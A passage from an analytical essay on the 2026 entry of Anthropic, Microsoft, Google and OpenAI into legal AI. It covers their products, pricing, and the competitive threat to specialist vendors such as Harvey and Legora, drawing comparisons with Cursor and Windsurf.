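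Investors sold legal publishers' shares heavily within days of the release of Anthropic's legal plugin. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) describes the plugin as a warning mainly to companies that sell little more than a wrapper around a model.

In April, Anthropic released a test version of Claude for Word, with contract review as its first example. The same month, the London firm Freshfields (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic. Freshfields had given 5,700 staff access to Claude through its own AI platform, and reported that their use of Claude rose by about 500% in six weeks. Use probably started low, so the percentage is not very informative. City AM's *Magic circle Freshfields to co-build legal AI with Anthropic* reported that the firm also agreed to help design Anthropic's next products.

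Like some of OpenAI's showcase law firms, Freshfields is not a typical customer. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists Freshfields' US arm as one of two outside law firms but does not state which party it represents.

Anthropic made its biggest release for lawyers on 12 May, when it announced more than 20 connectors and 12 plugins for particular kinds of practice (*Claude per il settore legale*, 2026). Each plugin begins with a short interview about the team's playbook, risk tolerance, house style and who has to approve exceptions. The corporate plugin can then work through a data room, draft board consents and keep a deal's closing checklist. The litigation plugin builds chronologies and drafts briefs. Claude also carries information between Word, Outlook, Excel and PowerPoint, so a lawyer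 who has marked up a contract can ask for a cover email without explaining the changes again.

Anthropic's plugins are cheap. Tokmakov (2026), in *Claude for Legal Review*, put the price at around $20 per user a month on top of an existing Claude subscription. Anthropic's announcement describes the plugins as open source and does not mention a separate charge, so the $20 may be the price of a Claude seat. Even at twice that price, the plugins would cost less than a fifth of the $250 a month that Asplund gave as Legora's initial price.

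Harvey was among the companies that supplied connectors, and Anthropic also tells legal technology companies they can build on its API. Mark Pike, an Anthropic lawyer, called this "a better together story" in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026).

There is some evidence that direct customers got a better model. Twelve practitioners from a group called LegalQuants tested Claude for Word for a week in April. According to the newsletter News You Can Use (2026), they found that lawyers who reached Claude through Harvey or Microsoft's Copilot typically got Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, while direct customers got the newer Opus 4.7. Anthropic may not have caused the difference. Harvey has to test each new model before it switches, and extended thinking uses more tokens, which Harvey would have to pay for. But a firm that compares the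 two products while Harvey lags behind will think less of Harvey whatever the reason.

### Microsoft's agent in Word

Microsoft introduced Legal Agent on 30 April. Much like Legora's add-in, it works in Word, where it checks a contract against a playbook, compares versions, and proposes tracked changes. It differs technically mainly in how it edits. According to Chauhan (2026), in *Word*, a layer of ordinary software controls how edits are applied and keeps the formatting, numbering and earlier tracked changes intact, and the language model does not generate every revision.

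This matters in a negotiation because a draft may already contain changes from both sides. If an AI tool rewrote a whole paragraph, the lawyer could no longer tell which words the other side had added. Ordinary software also gives the same result every time and costs less than a long answer from a model.

Some of the people who worked on Microsoft's Legal Agent in Word came from Robin AI, a failed London startup. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft puts Legal Agent inside Word, sharpening contract review competition* reported that Microsoft hired a team of 18 product managers and legal engineers from Robin AI in January.

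Artificial Lawyer's *Microsoft Launches Its Own Legal Agent For Word* argued that Microsoft's agent could matter more than Claude for Word, because lawyers do nearly all their work in Word and Microsoft makes Word. A month later, Artificial Lawyer reported that users did not find the agent good enough to have much effect. Microsoft first offered it only to US customers in an early-access program who used Word on Windows. In a notice to customers, Microsoft (2026) postponed the general release from mid-August to early September and then to early October. In mid-October, Microsoft launched a product for lawyers called Copilot for Legal.

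Microsoft sells software more than it sells models, and its Legal Agent seems to depend on Anthropic. A customer who worked out the agent's requirements commented under Chauhan's post that organisations must allow Anthropic to process their data. If so, Anthropic may earn money whether a lawyer reviews a contract in Harvey, Claude, or Microsoft's agent.

### Google's edition for lawyers

Google Cloud (2026) announced Gemini Enterprise for Legal on 25 August, three weeks before Astra for Law. According to UC Today, it is a plugin within Google's main AI application for businesses, so lawyers do not have to log in to a separate product. It comes with instructions for tasks such as checking citations, drafting briefs, and preparing a motion to seal, which asks a court to keep a document secret. It also connects to Harvey and to LexisNexis, which is not among the known partners of Astra for Law.

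The launch customers were the law firms Cleary, Weil, Williams & Connolly and, again, Freshfields. Freshfields has a multi-year partnership with Google as well as with Anthropic, so a lab that signs a large firm has not necessarily taken it from another vendor.

Google promises that its product inherits a firm's ethical walls through connectors to the document management system. OpenAI was still working on ethical walls with Latham & Watkins in September. Google's product was only a preview, though, and a firm would want to test the walls before using the product for two clients on opposite sides of a deal.

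Kurian (2026), who runs Google Cloud, wrote in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise for Legal* that a capable model is necessary but "nowhere near sufficient" for legal work. Harvey and Legora have used the same argument to explain why law firms should not simply buy a model from a company like Google.

### Four offers to the same lawyers

| Product | First buyers | Price | Where lawyers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
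| Anthropic's legal plugins | In-house departments, then law firms too | About $20 per user a month, according to Tokmakov | Claude Cowork and Microsoft Office |
| Microsoft's Legal Agent | Organisations with Copilot licences | Part of the Copilot licence | Word |
| Gemini Enterprise for Legal | Law firms and in-house departments | Not disclosed at launch | Google's Gemini Enterprise application |
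| Astra for Law | Selected US law firms, then ChatGPT Enterprise customers on request | Not public | ChatGPT and Codex |

TechRadar's *Google unveils Gemini AI plans specifically for legal and finance workers* noted that Google gave no price for its product. Anthropic and Microsoft both sell lawyers an add-on to software that many of their employers already have. According to News You Can Use, this would hurt vendors that offer only an "LLM with a legal skin". Astra for Law differs from the other three companies' products mainly in having its own index of US law. For contract work, an in-house department could get a similar result from any of the four products.

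That makes the separate effect of Astra for Law hard to measure. If an American company halves its Legora licences in March 2027, its lawyers may have moved to ChatGPT, but they could also have been using Claude since May or Word's agent since the autumn. Asking them would not be enough to isolate the effect, because a customer that chose ChatGPT might have chosen Claude if OpenAI had stayed out of law, and Legora would have lost the same licences. Together, the labs could greatly damage legal AI companies even if no single lab's product made much difference.

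Comparing countries would help measure the effect of Astra for Law while it is limited to the United States. If Legora lost 10% of its American customers and 6% of its British ones over the same six months (both figures are invented), the British rate would suggest how many American customers it would have lost anyway. The other four percentage points could be due to Astra for Law. But Microsoft's agent also started in the United States, American customers may be quicker to switch, and Legora does not publish such figures. Comparing firms that got early access with those that did not would be worse, because OpenAI chose firms that were already keen on its products.

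### Why labs want professional customers

Revenue is the most obvious reason. Goodman reported in June that both OpenAI and Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, and that selling to businesses was central to their plans. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, its recent revenue scaled up to a year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It had also committed to spend $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, nearly all of it on computing. That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its run-rate revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company's growth had slowed in the third quarter, though he thought it had probably picked up since.

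Law can add only a little to the labs' revenue. Harvey and Legora together have annual recurring revenue of about $600 million, or 0.7% of Anthropic's run rate. But legal sales alone do not have to justify the labs' investment in law, because a company that buys Claude for its lawyers may also buy it for its finance and sales departments. Anthropic's first legal plugin was one of a batch of 11, so it cannot have cost much to make.

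Labs may also be able to charge more for finished work than for model use, where competition holds prices down. Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* quotes OpenAI executives as saying that "the model alone is no longer the product". However, Anthropic charges only $20 a month, so for now it seems more interested in getting lawyers to use Claude than in earning a high margin from each of them.

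The third motive is feedback from experts, which a lab gets little of if it only sells tokens. Pike told Bloomberg Government that Anthropic had built its May tools on feedback from attorneys, and 20,000 people had signed up for its webinar on legal work. Software development provides stronger evidence that such information is valuable. Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed a partnership with the coding company Cursor, and Musk later said that SpaceX's Grok model had improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor's data. Labs cannot collect lawyers' documents in the same way because the documents are confidential. Labs therefore want partners such as Freshfields and Ironclad, which can help them create realistic tasks without handing over clients' papers.

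### Reasons to hold back

Supporting professional customers is expensive. A law firm that pays Harvey $1,200 per user a month expects to be able to call someone for help. The comments under Microsoft's announcement of Legal Agent give a small example of the help customers need. Several customers in the early-access program could not find the agent, and a Microsoft employee told them to restart Word. After a long conversation with Copilot, one of them discovered that his organisation's copy of Word was on the wrong update schedule.

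Zach Posner of The LegalTech Fund told Bloomberg Government that a company like Anthropic might get 80% of the way to being a good legal technology provider, but would struggle with the last 20% because it serves so many professions at once. Posner invests in legal startups, so he has reason to hope this is true. OpenAI's embedded engineers and its Deployment Company could help with the last 20%, but only for a limited number of customers.

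Liability is a weaker deterrent than it might seem. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had found 1,598 court cases involving AI-invented material by 9 June 2026, 1,115 of them in the United States. In one, an English judge admonished the law firm Pinsent Masons after a junior associate used AI to prepare inaccurate material for the court. When the judge questioned a citation, the associate sent an AI-written explanation that was also wrong. Goodman reports that the associate had received repeated reminders from the AI tool to check citations. The firm apologised and referred itself to the regulator.

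Courts have mostly blamed the lawyer in such cases, and the labs' terms are meant to keep the responsibility with lawyers. Anthropic tells users that a licensed attorney should review everything its plugin produces, and Microsoft makes users solely responsible for checking Legal Agent's work. A lab would still suffer if lawyers associated it with invented cases, and a judge might not accept such terms if the lab sold its product as a substitute for a lawyer.

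A lab that competes with its API customers may also drive them to another supplier. But OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little if Harvey and Legora left. Even if the two companies spent half their revenue on Anthropic's models, they would pay it $300 million a year, less than 0.4% of its revenue run rate. The greater risk is that companies in other industries would look for other suppliers too. Anthropic still competed with Cursor, which had much more leverage than Harvey.

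### What happened to Cursor and Windsurf

Cursor is a program for writing code with AI. Four students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched it in March 2023, and their company soon became one of Anthropic's most important customers. *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese history of the company by 鲍, cites an employee who said that Cursor accounted for 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue in the early days.

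In February 2025 Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code. 鲍 reports that Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial product. Developers liked it, and by late 2025 it was earning more than Cursor, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. By February 2026 its annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. OpenAI's Codex had reached $1 billion in January.

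Anthropic may have been sincere when it gave the assurance, but plans change when a product sells this well. Harvey and Legora should probably treat "better together" as a statement that may also be sincere now but could change.

Although a lab overtook Cursor, its own customer, in less than a year, Cursor's revenue kept growing because the market was growing fast enough for both. Sacra puts Cursor's annualised revenue at $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 and about $4 billion in 2026. Harvey's and Legora's strong sales this autumn therefore don't rule out a lab overtaking them.

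Despite its growth, Cursor was losing money on every dollar of sales, even before counting the cost of staff and offices, and it had trouble raising capital. On 5 January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, told an urgent all-staff meeting that Cursor had to build its own model. Cursor based its Composer models on Kimi, the model family that Harvey later used for Tenet. Developers liked Composer because it was cheap and fast.

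Training and running models takes a lot of computing power, which SpaceX had. In April, SpaceX and Cursor agreed that SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion or else pay it $10 billion and supply computing. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) reported that the purchase was completed on 14 August. Cursor said the deal would let it build stronger models that were cheaper to run, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. By November, Grok was the only model listed in the main menu of Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*.

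Cursor's founders and investors did very well out of the deal, but the company lost its independence. The price was also lower, relative to revenue, than what investors have paid for legal AI. SpaceX agreed to pay 22 to 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue, which was between $2 billion and $2.7 billion that spring. Harvey's September valuation was almost 39 times revenue.

Windsurf, a smaller competitor of Cursor, fared worse. Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to Claude in mid-2025, while OpenAI was negotiating to buy the company. The purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of the company in July.

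Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to its models because Windsurf seemed about to join a rival lab. If OpenAI bought Harvey, Anthropic and Google would have the same reason to stop supplying it. If they did, Harvey would lose the choice of models that it offers law firms. The minority stake held by OpenAI's startup fund has not led either lab to drop Harvey, and both included it in their own legal launches this year.

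### Where law differs from coding

A developer who prefers Claude Code can install it in minutes and cancel Cursor the same day, and many announced on social media that they had. A law firm first has to check a new product's security, consult clients, and train its lawyers, and it usually has to finish a contract with its current vendor. These delays slow any loss of customers for legal AI companies, but they also make customers slower to win back, because a firm that has switched to ChatGPT will not want to repeat the process soon.

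Code is also easier to check than a contract. A developer can run a program and its tests, and a lab can use the results to train the next model, but there is no such test for a contract clause. David Howorth of Avvoka, a document automation company, pointed out that a court will eventually find an invented case, but a plausible clause can be wrong for the deal. Alex Smith of iManage told Goodman that such mistakes may stay hidden until something goes wrong and someone scrutinizes the contract. Models will probably improve more slowly at this work than they did at coding, and cautious firms will value a supplier with lawyers on its staff.

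Concerns about confidentiality protect legal AI companies less than they might hope. In April Sir Colin Birss, a senior English judge, said that putting legal material into a public AI system breaches the confidentiality that privilege depends on. News You Can Use took this as a point in favour of Harvey and Legora. It is a good reason to avoid the consumer version of ChatGPT, but a firm could buy ChatGPT Enterprise instead of a specialist product. The specialists do have a lead in handling ethical walls and client instructions.

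Coding has no close equivalent to licensed legal content, because developers share huge amounts of code and documentation for free. This content protects the legal publishers far more than Harvey or Legora, which have to license it from the publishers.

Finance is more like law in these respects. Banks hold confidential client information and expensive licensed data, and regulators watch them closely. Google launched an edition for financial services together with its legal one. ITWeb's *Google takes Gemini AI into finance, legal sectors* (2026) describes it as a preview for corporate banking and capital markets. OpenAI released both Astra for Law and a product for financial services in September. It is too early to tell how these products will affect specialist vendors, but one bank has already had trouble buying directly from a lab. In April, Goldman Sachs cut off Claude for its bankers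 in Hong Kong after a strict reading of its contract with Anthropic. A law firm with offices in many countries could face the same problem, and a vendor that offers several labs' models might be able to provide a substitute.

### Tromans's three scenarios

Richard Tromans published three scenarios on 2 June. In the first, he predicted that some contract management companies would collapse. He thought the outcome depended on how much money and staff the labs would commit to law.

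In Tromans's first scenario, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft commit fully to the legal market. They hire from legal technology companies and law firms, place engineers with customers, and build support teams or use consultants. OpenAI has done much of this. Google, which Tromans left out, has signed partners including Accenture, Deloitte and KPMG. But the labs have not visibly taken the in-house contract work that he expected them to win. Harvey and Legora have both grown since June, and no large contract management company is known to have collapsed.

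In the second scenario, the labs dabble. They release tools that customers have to adapt themselves, provide little support, and take some business from the established companies without breaking them. This described Anthropic and Microsoft fairly well in the summer. Anthropic's plugins are templates for customers to finish, and Michael Kennedy of Addleshaw Goddard called the labs' legal tools "surface-level" compared with specialist products. He said a firm would have to adjust Anthropic's plugin to its own work and sort out where the data is stored, which Harvey and Legora already handle. Tromans also predicted that selling would get harder as buyers learned what the labs could offer. That had begun by May, before he wrote, when Chris Audet of the research firm Gartner said many clients were asking whether to spend their money on a general AI product or a legal one.

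In the third scenario, the labs lose interest because law earns them less than they hoped. Tromans thought Microsoft might drop out but OpenAI and Anthropic would not, since law is part of their business with large companies. No lab has shown signs of leaving yet. OpenAI updated Astra for Law within two months, and Microsoft followed its agent with a wider product. But it is too early to rule this scenario out, because a lab would lose interest after a year or two of poor sales. A lab could also easily neglect its plugins, since they cost little to make.

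OpenAI is now closest to the first scenario, while Anthropic and Google are somewhere between the first and the second. With four large companies in the market, the labs may also spend much of their effort taking customers from one another.
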